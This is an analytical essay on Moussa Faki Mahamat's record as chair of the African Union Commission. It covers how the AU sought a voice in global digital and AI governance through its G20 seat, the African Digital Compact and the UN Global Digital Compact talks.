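# Moussa Faki Mahamat on African Sovereignty and Voice in Global Technology Governance

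## Who Faki is and what his office let him say

Moussa Faki Mahamat is a Chadian diplomat who chaired the African Union Commission from March 2017 to March 2025. The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, and the Commission is its permanent executive and secretariat. During his eight years as chair, the AU joined the G20, the forum of large economies, and took part in the UN talks on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Faki argued for African influence over global rules in general, and in a few texts from 2024 he applied that argument to digital technology. He did not develop a doctrine on AI, and most of the AU's documents on AI from his time came from other people in the organisation.

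Faki's longest passage on AI by name is a few sentences long. It comes near the end of *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat Chairperson of the African Union Commission* (2024), which he gave in Accra on 18 July 2024 to the Executive Council, the AU's body of foreign ministers. He had already covered the budget, the audits, several new agencies and a disciplinary case, and he went on to discuss sport afterwards. Turning to the UN's upcoming Summit of the Future, he spoke of the "ambivalence" of AI, whose uses can go against accepted ethical principles, and called this a sensitive matter for African "cultures, beliefs and values". He said that, "in a spirit of critical vigilance", the AU had worked out the African Digital Compact, a statement of digital priorities, and the Continental AI Strategy, a plan for developing, using and governing AI in Africa.

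That is a reasonable attitude to AI, but it falls well short of a doctrine, because Faki did not say which uses he would restrict, who should control African data or what he wanted from foreign technology companies. He said even less elsewhere. His speech at the UN summit that September, *Intervention de S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat* (2024), has one line on the "digital revolution" and nothing on AI. His farewell to the AU's heads of state, *Allocution du Président de la Commission de l'Union africaine* (2025), mentions AI once, in a passage on education, as a field in which the world now competes.

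### Career

Faki, a constitutional lawyer, was prime minister of Chad from June 2003 to February 2005 and foreign minister from April 2008 to January 2017. As foreign minister he also chaired the AU's Executive Council, so he had worked within the body he would later answer to. His official African Union biography, *H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, presents him mainly as a peace broker and does not mention digital policy.

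The heads of state elected him chairperson of the Commission in January 2017 and again in February 2021. He was the first person to serve two consecutive terms, according to The EastAfrican's *What roles does the AU Commission chairperson perform?* (2024). In his farewell speech he credited Chad's late president, Idriss Déby, with the idea that he should run.

### Who decides in the African Union

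The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, makes the Assembly of heads of state and government the supreme organ. The Assembly sets common policies, adopts the budget and appoints the chair of the Commission. The Executive Council answers to the Assembly and decides policy in areas of common interest, including communications, science and technology. Both bodies decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The Commission serves both bodies. Its chair, deputy chair and six commissioners have four-year terms, renewable once.

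The Continental AI Strategy shows how a text could move through this system without Faki making the decision at any stage. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led its preparation, according to the acknowledgements in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). African ministers for communications and information technology endorsed it in June 2024. The African Union (2024) then announced that the strategy and the African Digital Compact would go to the Executive Council in July "for consideration and adoption". Faki likewise told the Council that both texts would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations once the ministers had considered and adopted them. The Council adopted both.

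The Commission has functions of its own. Its Statutes appear in the same volume as the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, in an edition that predates the cut from eight commissioners to six. Under Article 3 of the Statutes, the Commission initiates proposals for the other organs, drafts common positions (negotiating lines that member states agree to defend together) and coordinates what those states do in international negotiations. It also represents the Union, but only "under the guidance of and as mandated by" the Assembly and the Council. Its chair is the chief executive and legal representative, has the right to speak at the opening of every summit, and may not take instructions from any government.

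The chair cannot issue anything that binds a state. Only the Assembly and the Executive Council can issue regulations, which apply in every member state, or directives, which set an objective and let each government choose the means. Their recommendations, declarations and resolutions are not binding, and a speech by the Commission chair has less formal standing than any of these. Campaigners understood this. In July 2024 a coalition of civic technology and civil society groups published MISA's *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government* (2024), which urged Faki "to stress" to member states the importance of implementing the AU's data policy framework but did not ask him to enforce it.

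The chair's role is still more than clerical. Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023) describes how the Commission often sets the agenda, writes the draft and convenes the meeting. Member states may "accept, vary or reject" the result, but the discretion involved in this work amounts to a secondary kind of decision-making. Amani Africa also ties the influence of such bodies to the technical capacities of member states. If that is right, a Commission draft should carry more weight on AI than on a border dispute, at least with a foreign ministry that has diplomats who know the border but nobody who works on AI.

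Article 3 also lists the areas in which the Assembly and the Council may delegate action to the Commission, such as pandemics, food security and negotiations on trade and debt. Digital technology is not on the list, but the last item covers every other area "in which a common position has been established". So a common position on digital rules, besides getting 55 governments to say the same thing, lets the Assembly and the Council give the Commission chair a mandate he could not give himself.

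Faki chaired the AU Commission, a post people often confuse with chair of the AU itself. The AU chair is a sitting head of state whom the Assembly elects for one year, by rotation. Faki worked with eight of them, from Alpha Condé of Guinea to Mohamed Ould Ghazouani of Mauritania. Under the Constitutive Act, the AU chair also represents the Union, so The EastAfrican undersells the post by calling it ceremonial. The Commission chair serves for years and knows the issues well, but a president outranks him.

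### "Sufficient margin to act"

Faki thought the chair's office was too weak. In his speech to the AU summit on 17 February 2024, he complained that the Commission chair is the organisation's legal representative on paper but "paradoxically" lacks "sufficient margin to act urgently on strategic questions" (full French text in Financial Afrik, 2024; quotations translated). He called this the first shortcoming that the AU's institutional reform had left unresolved. He said he felt free to raise it because his mandate was almost over and the solution would no longer concern him personally. A year later, he told the heads of state that he had written to them some months earlier about, among other things, the chair's reduced power of initiative, and had asked them to bring that power into line with the duties that now come with the post.

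Faki's request for more power for his own office invites some scepticism, although its timing helps his case. A bigger caveat is that he made it in a speech about wars, coups and summit decisions that governments ignore, not about technology. Urgency matters more in a coup than in a UN negotiation that lasts for months. On digital rules, Faki was limited more by the need for prior approval. He could call for a common African position and have his staff draft one, but he could not declare that Africa had one without that approval.

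These limits only partly explain why Faki left no doctrine on AI. Nothing in the Statutes stopped him from giving a speech about it, and he was blunt on other subjects, including Gaza and the failings of the presidents he was addressing. His successor, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti, devoted a whole address to AI a week after taking office, *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission* (2025). The comparison is a little unfair to Faki, because Youssouf was speaking to a ministerial meeting of the AU's Peace and Security Council that was already about AI and its effects on peace, security and governance. Still, his address shows that the office allowed such a speech. The more likely explanation is that Faki was focused on peace and security, and that AI was Abou-Zeid's responsibility.

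### Agenda 2063

As Commission chair, Faki could not make policy, but he could argue from policy that the member states had already made. His main source was Agenda 2063, which United Nations University's *Shaping Africa's Digital Future* describes as a 50-year framework for social and economic transformation that the AU adopted in 2013. Six of its seven aspirations concern the continent itself: inclusive growth, integration, good governance, peace, cultural identity, and development that draws on its people, especially women and the young. The seventh is that Africa should be a strong and influential partner in the world.

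In his farewell speech Faki called the plan the Union's "strategic doctrinal compass" (translated). He used it as a guide at the UN in September 2024, when he said that the aims of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance, overlapped with the seven aspirations. This was a safe position because no African government could object to a goal it had already signed up to. It was also very general. The seventh aspiration gives a reason to want influence over the rules for AI but no guidance on what those rules should be.

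### What counts as his own view

Faki's record consists of speeches, mostly in French, one signed preface on digital policy, and posts on X. Officials usually draft texts like these. The Commission chair has a cabinet under a chief of staff, whose offices include strategic planning, legal advice and communication, and The EastAfrican remarks that the chair's speeches "must be tailored". The useful test for any passage is therefore whether a competent official would have written much the same thing for any chair.

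By that test, the summit speeches of February 2024 and February 2025 are the best evidence of what Faki himself thought. An adviser is unlikely to have volunteered the complaint about the chair's powers on his behalf. The same is true of his farewell speech's apology for his own mistakes and its call for the unconditional release of Mohamed Bazoum, the deposed president of Niger. In 2025 Faki also returned to several of his arguments from 2024, which suggests that he believed them, or at least did not regret them.

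The Accra speech, which contains the passage on AI, is weaker evidence. Faki was reporting to ministers on the business before them, and departments probably supplied much of the material. The English version looks like a translation (it describes investment in sport as "a quasi lever magic" for young people), so it would be unwise to infer much from a single word such as "ambivalence". Faki also mistakenly called AI governance the major theme of the Summit of the Future, where it was one subject among many. Someone with a well-developed interest in AI governance would probably have caught the mistake.

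His preface to the African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024), a call for common positions on digital policy and AI governance, is good evidence of what he was willing to sign, though it does little to show authorship. The acknowledgements don't name Faki. They credit a team of Commission officials under Abou-Zeid, with contributions from the AU's group of cybersecurity experts and technical support from GIZ, the German development agency. Abou-Zeid, not Faki, also signed the foreword to the Continental AI Strategy.

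Posts on X are the least informative source, because communications staff can write them and a post is too short for an argument. They are mainly useful for establishing when the chair publicly welcomed something.

An official text that someone else drafted still matters, because a signature or a speech commits the office, but it supports a narrower claim. Faki signed a call for African countries to coordinate on AI governance and put the Commission's AI strategy before the ministers, but that is not enough to say that he himself had a strategy for AI.

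### The three parts of his case

Faki's general argument about influence had three parts. First, he held that Africa needs a seat where the rules are discussed. In 2025 he said the continent "cannot remain mute and inactive" (translated) as the debate over a new world order went on. Second, it needs a common position, so that its governments do not negotiate one by one. Third, it needs its own money and the will to carry out what it has agreed, because a position that depends on other people's funding is not really independent. Faki developed all three points mostly with diplomacy, security and the AU's finances in mind, and applied them to technology only late.

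## The G20 seat and what it gave Africa on digital technology and AI

G20 leaders admitted the African Union (AU) as a permanent member at their summit in New Delhi on 9 September 2023. Until then, the group had consisted of 19 countries and the European Union. South Africa, which had belonged since the group's founding in 1999, was the only African member, and the AU attended as an invited organisation.

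Faki was one of many who campaigned for the seat. In February 2023, the African Union's heads of state credited Macky Sall, president of Senegal and outgoing AU chair, with requesting it (African Union, 2023). The Mo Ibrahim Foundation, in its *Statement* (2023), also thanked Sall for having "set the ball rolling". Ruth Namatovu, in the Wilson Center's *Africa's Bargaining Chip to the G20*, counted seven years of lobbying, which would put the start in 2016, before Faki took office. Both accounts can be right only if Sall's request came late in a longer campaign. Namatovu also noted that US president Joe Biden had backed the AU's admission in 2022. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in *G20* (2023) that the EU had "strongly supported" it. In New Delhi, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi invited Azali Assoumani, president of Comoros and that year's AU chair, to join the other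 leaders, according to Xinhua's *AU hails its entry into G20 as full member*.

### What Faki claimed for the seat

Faki responded in a post on X, which AFP reported the same day. He wrote that membership, "for which we have long been advocating", would provide a "propitious framework for amplifying advocacy in favor of the Continent" and for Africa's "effective contribution" to meeting global challenges.

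This claim is modest, since Faki described a framework for advocacy but did not predict that the advocacy would succeed. The part about contribution is more ambitious because it presents Africa as helping to solve other people's problems as well as seeking help with its own. He did not mention technology, and the post would apply equally well to debt, vaccines or climate.

Faki returned to the subject of African influence in February 2024, when he complained that the Commission chair had little room to act, in September 2024, when he appealed to Agenda 2063, and in February 2025, when he warned against staying silent. None of these remarks concerns the G20's work on AI, but the complaint fits the G20 well, because the AU had given the Commission chair only a supporting role there.

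### How a seat becomes influence

Under the rules the African Union (2025) set out in February 2025, the head of state who chairs the AU represents it at G20 summits. The Commission chair assists there and at foreign ministers' meetings. When ministers for a particular sector meet, the chair of the relevant AU technical committee leads, with help from the responsible commissioner. So the Commission chair has no assigned role in the meetings where G20 ministers negotiate over digital technology.

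In *What kind of influence can Africa wield at the G20?* (2024), the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, saw this division of labour as a sign that African governments were still reluctant to let the Commission speak for them. It added that the choice of sherpa, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf between summits, had been contentious. By early 2025 the AU had split the work between the Commission and a member state. Albert Muchanga, the commissioner for trade and industry, was the sherpa, and Sara Silva, an Angolan official, was the deputy.

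In the *Decision on the Report on the Modalities of Participation and Priorities* (2024), the African Union's foreign ministers set out how the AU would agree its positions for the G20. Listed partner institutions do the research, the Commission uses it to draft positions, and the AU's policy organs adopt them before anyone presents them at the G20. Many of the listed institutions are banks, and none is devoted to digital technology. Technology was also missing from the AU's six priorities for its first three years in the group. These were Agenda 2063, reform of international finance, agriculture, the energy transition, trade, and credit ratings together with vaccine manufacturing.

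The AU therefore entered the G20 with no specific priority on AI. Five months later, the same ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy, which AU negotiators could then cite, although Faki had presented it as a tool for the UN talks.

The G20 handles most digital business through its Digital Economy Working Group, where officials negotiate on an agenda set largely by the presidency, which is that year's host country. If everyone agrees, the ministers issue a declaration. If not, the host issues a chair's statement in its own name. UN agencies and other partners supply toolkits and reports, and the leaders may carry a few sentences over into their own declaration at the end of the year. None of this is legally binding on governments. But because the G20 works by consensus, a permanent member can block a declaration by refusing to agree, which an invited organisation cannot do.

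### Brazil in 2024, South Africa in 2025

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the AU among the members in *Results of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting* (2024), its account of that September's meeting in Maceió, Brazil. The G20 digital ministers' declaration (2024) noted "with concern" that AI could widen the gap between and within countries. It called for cooperation on skills, joint research and voluntary technology transfer, and for helping developing countries use data and computing resources. The passages on AI refer to developing countries in general and include no programme or money for Africa. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the leaders' declaration from Rio de Janeiro two months later similarly called for international cooperation on AI that takes in the perspectives of developed and developing nations. Brazil would probably have sought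 much the same language even if the AU had not been a member.

South Africa made Africa a G20 topic in its own right. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and the AU worked with it on the AI for Africa initiative. In February 2025 Téte António, Angola's foreign minister and head of the AU delegation, told his G20 counterparts that the task force's plans were closely linked to Africa's priorities, and cited the Continental AI Strategy. Faki was then in his last weeks in office, and the AU's press release does not list him among the delegates.

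The clearest statement of what the AU wanted from the seat came after he had left. On 30 September 2025 Selma Malika Haddadi, in *Keynote Statement*, spoke as the Commission's deputy chair at an AI for Africa summit in Cape Town that the G20 and the AU held together. The AU's place at the table was "not courtesy", she argued, and full membership made it responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". She defined digital sovereignty as "agency" and listed what it would take:

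- investment in AI infrastructure, connectivity and computing power
- digital identity and data systems that work across borders
- protection of African data as a strategic asset
- intellectual property that Africans own

Haddadi added that sovereignty did not mean isolation, and ended by asking for support for the initiative. Her list of things to advocate for was an advance on Faki's 2023 post, which had asked for a place to advocate.

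The initiative itself had less substance. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a text by the task force's chair, describes it as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the AU, and promises that "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". In their Johannesburg declaration that November, the G20 leaders (2025) weakened this to "We encourage the promotion of access". They endorsed the initiative more strongly, however, with a "welcome" where the task force had only "acknowledged" it. They also endorsed "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", wording that suited the AU well. But neither text specifies an amount of money or computing power, and both leave resources to "voluntary contributions".

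The big pledge at the Johannesburg summit came from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a G20 member. It promised $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services across Africa, according to Reuters reporter Nellie Peyton and to Vanessa Ghanem (2025) in *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa*. The summit gave the Emirates an audience for the pledge, but the reports present it as the Emirates' own programme, so crediting it to the AU's seat would be a stretch.

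There was also less agreement in 2025 than the leaders' declaration suggests. The digital ministers' talks ended in a chair's statement because, according to *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) by the policy institute Research ICT Africa, the United States rejected the proposed declaration. In *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), the institute called the result a "collapsed compromise". Its disappointment is unsurprising because it had helped shape South Africa's agenda, but it had also followed the talks from inside. The United States later boycotted the presidency, so the government with the most leverage over the leading AI companies took no part in the leaders' endorsement of AI for Africa.

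### Alone at the table in 2026

The United States then took over the presidency and excluded South Africa. ANI (2025), citing the State Department, listed the AU among the participants in the first sherpas' meeting in Washington in December 2025, which South Africa did not attend. The American list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), published on 7 December, confirmed that the ban covers President Cyril Ramaphosa and other officials. Three years after New Delhi, the AU had become Africa's only voice in the group. South Africa's exclusion also shows that a permanent seat gives a member little protection from a hostile host.

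Some Africans wanted the AU to stay away from Miami in solidarity, Channel Africa's *AU to convene G20 retreat in Equatorial Guinea* reported in April 2026. The Commission chose to keep taking part. At the retreat in Malabo, its trade commissioner and new sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, said that the AU had raised the exclusion through diplomatic channels, according to the African Union. She warned that the exclusion could undermine the G20's inclusiveness and consensus, but she wanted the seat to produce "tangible development gains".

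Raul Alfaro-Pelico (2026) reported in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States' G20 Presidency* that the AU tried to shift the innovation working group's focus from speeding up technology to the ability to absorb it. AI will do little for African clinics or farms without reliable electricity, affordable connections, local data and tests in African languages. The AU's requests included flexible intellectual property rules, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some rules relaxed) and technical standards that small firms can meet.

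The ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, gave a first indication of how much this had achieved. The G20's innovation statement (2026), dated 2 September, does not mention Africa, the AU or the AI for Africa initiative. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which accompanied it, the ministers favoured existing sector rules over new ones and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. MeriTalk reported that the members adopted the statement by consensus, but it does not list the delegations, so it is unclear whether the AU attended.

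A few of the AU's requests have counterparts in these texts. The ministers endorsed sandboxes, recognised that open standards help small firms to trade, and encouraged help for developing countries with intellectual property systems. Sandboxes already suited the American preference for light regulation, so the AU can't claim much credit for them. Electricity and African languages are absent from the texts. The ministers also listed "unnecessary data localization mandates" (rules that keep data inside a country) among the trade barriers to identify and address. The word "unnecessary" leaves governments some room to keep such rules, but the passage is hard to reconcile with Haddadi's wish to guard African data as a strategic asset.

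The AU was no more combative on finance. In September, the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026) described a meeting of finance ministers at which China withheld support from four paragraphs of the outcome. The AU accepted the whole outcome, including language welcoming the "successful streamlining" of the agenda, from which the Americans had removed most of South Africa's development work.

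### Is the seat mainly symbolic?

In early 2024, sceptical European analysts had warned the Institute for Security Studies off the record that the AU might lend legitimacy to rich countries' dominance without shaping any outcomes. In *How Africa organizes itself will make or break AU's G21 membership*, Faten Aggad and Solomon Dersso (2024) thought the potential benefits were significant but depended on how Africa organised itself.

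Two years of membership had not fixed that. According to Alfaro-Pelico, the participants at Malabo found that the AU has positions but lacks the expertise to negotiate their detailed wording in several working groups at once. Its G20 coordination unit was still not permanent. The Institute for Security Studies could find no published version of the roadmap the retreat was supposed to produce. Its regional director, Paul-Simon Handy, said that South Africa, although excluded itself, was still helping the AU to frame its contribution.

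Those who think the seat has already produced results point to 2025. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* read the Johannesburg declaration as a sign of a stronger African role in emerging technology. AI for Africa is good evidence for that view, because the AU helped design the scheme and the G20 leaders then endorsed it. The experts whom the Institute for Security Studies consulted in 2024 had expected the AU to be able to set agendas in this way. Although the declaration is not binding, officials can cite it in the next negotiation.

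The AU held the same seat in all three years but got very different results: sympathetic language about developing countries under Brazil, a scheme of its own under South Africa, and no mention under the United States. The host explains these differences better than the seat does. The seat still had some value in 2025, because South Africa acting alone would have had a harder time presenting AI for Africa as a continental project, and it needed the AU's strategy to give the scheme content. But the seat seems to have helped mainly by adding to the efforts of a friendly presidency.

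This record supports Faki's modest claim of 2023, but supports Haddadi's bolder one for only a single year. Africa's advocacy on AI reached meetings it had not reached before, but it won no commitment of computing power or money from the G20 itself. The view that the seat is symbolic goes too far if it implies that this result is inevitable, because the AU has barely used its right to object, and some of what it lacks is fairly cheap. Alfaro-Pelico's first recommendation was to make the coordination unit permanent and have member states lend it officials from their finance ministries. For AI, the AU would also need people who can spot a data localisation clause in a draft and have instructions on what to say about it.

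## A common African position for the UN's Global Digital Compact

Faki's most direct statement on AI governance is the one-page preface he signed for the African Digital Compact, which the African Union published in July 2024 while governments at the UN were negotiating a Global Digital Compact. He wrote that African countries "must coordinate common positions on digital policy and AI governance issues". He also wanted them to participate effectively in the UN talks and "speak with a unified voice".

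Most of the preface is about opportunity. Faki thought a young and increasingly connected population could help Africa to "leapfrog stages of development", and he asked governments to invest in infrastructure, skills, research, cybersecurity and data governance. He expressed caution in half of one sentence, where he said Africa should unleash the potential of digital technology and also create "the necessary guardrails for a safer and healthier digital environment". He combined the same two themes throughout his remarks on AI to the foreign ministers in Accra that month.

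He did not say what the guardrails should prevent, or whether governments, companies or the UN should build them. He also did not say what the common positions should be, but wrote of them as something African governments still had to work out, and the document that follows his preface confirms this.

### What the African Digital Compact asked for

The African Digital Compact has ten pillars, most of them about access, infrastructure, skills and security. Under pillar eight, which covers AI, the Compact calls for national AI strategies, regulation that gets stricter as the risk rises, and oversight bodies to check AI systems against ethical standards and African values. It also calls for national and regional pools of African data, so that developers can build models suited to African needs. Nearly all of this is work for African governments. The pillar covers international cooperation only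 briefly, calling for the AU to add AI to its partnerships with other regions and for Africans to take an active part in international discussions on governing AI.

Pillar ten, which deals with those discussions, aims to make Africa "a pivotal player in global digital governance" through fair representation in international forums, alliances with other regions, better-trained negotiators and global standards that suit African goals. But negotiators need to know which sentences of a draft to defend and which to strike out, and "fair and significant representation" doesn't specify how many seats Africa wants, on which body, or who would fill them.

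Chapter IV is closer in form to a negotiating text, with eight headings that each have an objective and a list of tasks. Under its proposals for AI and other new technologies, governments would protect the public while encouraging innovation, and multilateral organisations would help them learn to govern the technology. The headings follow the UN Secretary-General's policy brief of May 2023 almost word for word, but by 2024 the UN drafts had five objectives. The AU's drafters seem to have based the chapter on the previous year's proposal and not updated it.

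Appendix I, the guidance for negotiators, is outdated in the same way. Its title describes the UN negotiations as "forthcoming", although they had begun in April. It gives the AI pillar a different name and narrower content, mainly ethics. The drafters also called their text "this Common Position" in some places and "elements of guidance", which governments can ignore, in others.

The most distinctive part of the appendix is a set of six principles. The first is sovereignty, including the right of states to govern their cyberspace "without external interference". The others are international cooperation, human rights, responsibility for harm that originates on a state's territory, peaceful settlement of disputes, and non-intervention. The principles closely resemble an earlier AU common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, so the AU had already shown it could agree on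 a fairly technical subject, at least on rules for how states treat one another.

### The earlier requests from Cape Town

Africans had sent the UN a more specific set of requests a year before. In July 2023 the Economic Commission for Africa, the UN's regional commission for the continent, held a meeting in Cape Town of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups from 32 of its members. The commission's *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023), which came out of the meeting, called for a global fund for infrastructure innovation and easier transfer of technology. On AI, it called for rules on liability and on redress for people affected by automated decisions.

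They also proposed that a gigabyte of mobile data should cost no more than 2% of average monthly income to count as affordable. The AU's guidance for negotiators uses a different target, taken from an older AU strategy, of no more than one US cent per "mb". If "mb" means megabyte, that is about $10 a gigabyte, which would pass the Cape Town test only where average income is at least $500 a month.

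The texts also differ on digital sovereignty. The Cape Town declaration lists data localisation and "cybersovereignty policies" among the practices that fragment the internet and, in Africa, worsen the digital divide. A year later, the AU's guidance put the sovereignty of states first. Some difference is natural between a mixed meeting and a document written for governments, and the Cape Town participants did recommend weighing data sovereignty against the benefits of letting data cross borders. But digital sovereignty is probably the hardest question for a unified African voice, and neither text makes much progress on it.

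### Too late to set the agenda

In November 2023 the AU's communications ministers asked the Commission to write the African Digital Compact and planned a special session in early 2024 to approve it, but the session didn't take place until June. By then the Zambian and Swedish missions, which led the UN talks, had already circulated a first draft of the Global Digital Compact. They scheduled its first reading for 12 April, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*.

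CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* reported that that first draft already included an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance, so the AU's text can't have been the source of either idea. The AU text's AI pillar, chapter IV and guidance for negotiators also contain no specific request for a UN panel, dialogue or fund on AI.

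The African Digital Compact almost came too late for the negotiations it was meant to support. On 12 July the Zambian and Swedish missions circulated a third revision of the Global Digital Compact under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by the deadline. The deadline was 16 July, according to *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) by ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. The AU's foreign ministers were due to consider the African Digital Compact in Accra two days later. If no government had objected, the negotiations would have ended by then.

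DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) reported that more than ten states and groups objected, including the United States, the European Union, Russia and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. A further draft was open for public comment on 22 August, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). African negotiators therefore had about two more months to use their new guidance, which came too late to set the agenda but could still affect the wording.

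It is hard to tell whether it did so. From July, only member states took part in the talks, behind closed doors. African governments also had other ways to exert influence. Most belong to the G77, and Zambia was helping to run the talks, although a country in that role is supposed to be neutral. An African preference that reached the final text through the G77 would look the same as one that dozens of other developing countries shared.

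### What the final text kept

The best available check is to trace the African requests from the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, to the version governments adopted on 22 September.

| Request | Who made it | UN draft, June 2024 | Final text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price ceiling for internet access | Economic Commission for Africa | Entry-level broadband below 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | Prices "accessible to the widest section of the population" |
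| A new global fund | Economic Commission for Africa, for infrastructure | A global fund for AI, but none for infrastructure | "Voluntary financing options" for AI skills and capacity |
| Rules on AI liability and redress | Economic Commission for Africa | Transparency, accountability and human oversight, but no liability rules for AI | The same |
| Fair representation in global governance | African Union | "Full and equal representation of all countries" in governing new technology | The same promise, for AI |
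| Diverse data for AI | African Union | Support for representative data sets and affordable computing power | The same |

Negotiators kept the general promises but dropped most of the numbers and funding. The promises that match the AU's requests were already in the June draft, so their inclusion in the final text is little evidence of the African Digital Compact's influence. Negotiators also replaced a target of a 50% increase in financing for development data with an increase of no stated size. Part of the reason may be that, according to DENIC's account of the July objections, Western governments disliked the new institutions and processes proposed in the chapters on data and AI, and a global fund would have added another institution.

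Developing countries did gain some things over the summer. The final text has a new principle on providing them with the "required means of implementation", including finance and technology, but the technology is to be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owners can refuse. More promisingly, governments asked a UN working group on data governance to report back, and its recommendations may cover how to share the benefits of data, wording that was not in the June draft. African governments could use it to argue that people whose data trains an AI system should get something in return.

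Alison Gillwald, who directs Research ICT Africa, criticized the result in the organization's *Harnessing global cooperation*, describing "a significant erosion of principles of equity, redress" and of commitments to "international solidarity funding beyond AI". The changes since June largely support her point about funding. If anything, the erosion was wider than "beyond AI" suggests, because the AI fund shrank too.

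Gillwald nevertheless thought it "perhaps a triumph" that governments had agreed on anything, given the geopolitical tensions. Her institute had contributed to the consultations, so it had some reason to want the outcome to be worthwhile, but her argument is a good one. In July the United States, Russia and the G77 had all rejected the same text, presumably for different reasons, and a collapse would have left Africa without the panel, the dialogue or the working group on data. Holding out would have made sense only if a better deal was likely, and a year later the United States would not even accept the G20's declaration on digital technology.

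### Faki at the Summit of the Future

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a much broader agreement on peace, development and UN reform. Faki Mahamat spoke in a three-minute slot at the summit in New York the same day, in French (quotations translated).

He began by saying that multilateralism had been in clear decline for some time, and that "power politics" had come back in force as states acted alone instead. He called for a multilateralism "of solidarity, not hostility", of respect, peace, sharing, freedom and equality. He welcomed the Pact because it was built on rejecting power politics, a position he said the AU had always defended. African governments would generally want rules for the same reason, since a country with few AI companies and little computing power has more to gain from a negotiated rule than from a contest of power.

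Faki claimed that the Pact's "60 actions" and the five objectives of the Global Digital Compact overlapped with Agenda 2063. The adopted Pact has 56 actions, so he was either rounding up or working from an earlier draft. The overlap is real but loose. Closing digital divides plainly serves inclusive growth, and a say in AI governance serves the aspiration to global influence. Other links are harder to draw. When the AU's drafters matched the African Digital Compact to the aspiration on cultural identity, they wrote only that its goals "suggest support" for platforms that promote African heritage. Such a broad overlap was a good reason for the AU to endorse the UN texts, but it didn't mean that Africa had got what it wanted from them.

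Faki said the AU had strategies and action plans in all these areas, but a shortage of funding badly hampered them, as did "deficiencies of governance, which there is no point in hiding". The AU had deep questions about the means of carrying out the Pact's actions, he said. Many promises had been made before, and he hoped that "this time the wealthy keep their commitments". He also hoped that Africa and other regions would find within themselves the intelligence, will and solidarity they needed. He ended by asking the next G20 summit to put the proposals into practice.

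Faki was right to raise funding. The June draft had said in its opening lines that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means, but negotiators had removed that sentence. He spoke of the wealthy in general, however, and did not mention the AI fund or any other weakened commitment, although those were the best evidence for his complaint. He had only three minutes and little reason to attack a text on the day his organisation endorsed it, but his case stayed at the level of principle even when specific evidence was available. His admission about African governance is harder to dismiss as routine. It made his appeal to rich countries more credible because he acknowledged that money was not the only thing missing.

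### From the Continental AI Strategy to the UN's AI bodies

The AU's fullest account of how to take part in AI governance is in a separate document, its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). In her foreword, Commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid set out five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. The strategy then lists fifteen action areas, including regulation, start-ups, data and technical standards. The fourteenth is to speed up African participation in global AI governance.

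Here the drafters were frank about the obstacles. Most of the forums are in rich countries, and travel is expensive. African officials often don't hear about relevant meetings, or lack the technical background to follow them. African experts do appear at the centre of these discussions, but the strategy counts this as part of the brain drain. To improve matters, the drafters proposed:

- a high-level mechanism, overseen by the AU Commission, to coordinate member states on AI
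- workshops to agree common African positions before major events
- training for diplomats and ministry officials
- African bids to host global AI meetings

They also wanted the Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", a subject Faki never raised in his main speeches of the period. These proposals are more practical than anything in the African Digital Compact's pillar on global governance. They also confirm that a common position on AI was still only planned in July 2024.

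The final UN compact gave the AU a place to present a common African position. Governments committed to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with "balanced geographic representation", to assess evidence on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested groups. Both commitments were weaker than in the June draft, which had promised annual reports from the panel and an annual dialogue. The final text dropped the word "annual" from both. The General Assembly set up the two bodies in August 2025, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026.

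The two bodies call for different kinds of African influence. Members of an independent panel are meant to judge evidence, not defend a position agreed by the AU, so Africa needs enough well-qualified scientists on the panel, with access to data on how AI affects Africans. A common position would be useful in the dialogue. But the strategy's timetable set aside 2025 and 2026 for building governance frameworks, raising money and training staff, with the core projects to start only in 2028. The AU was therefore due to be still preparing when the first dialogue met.

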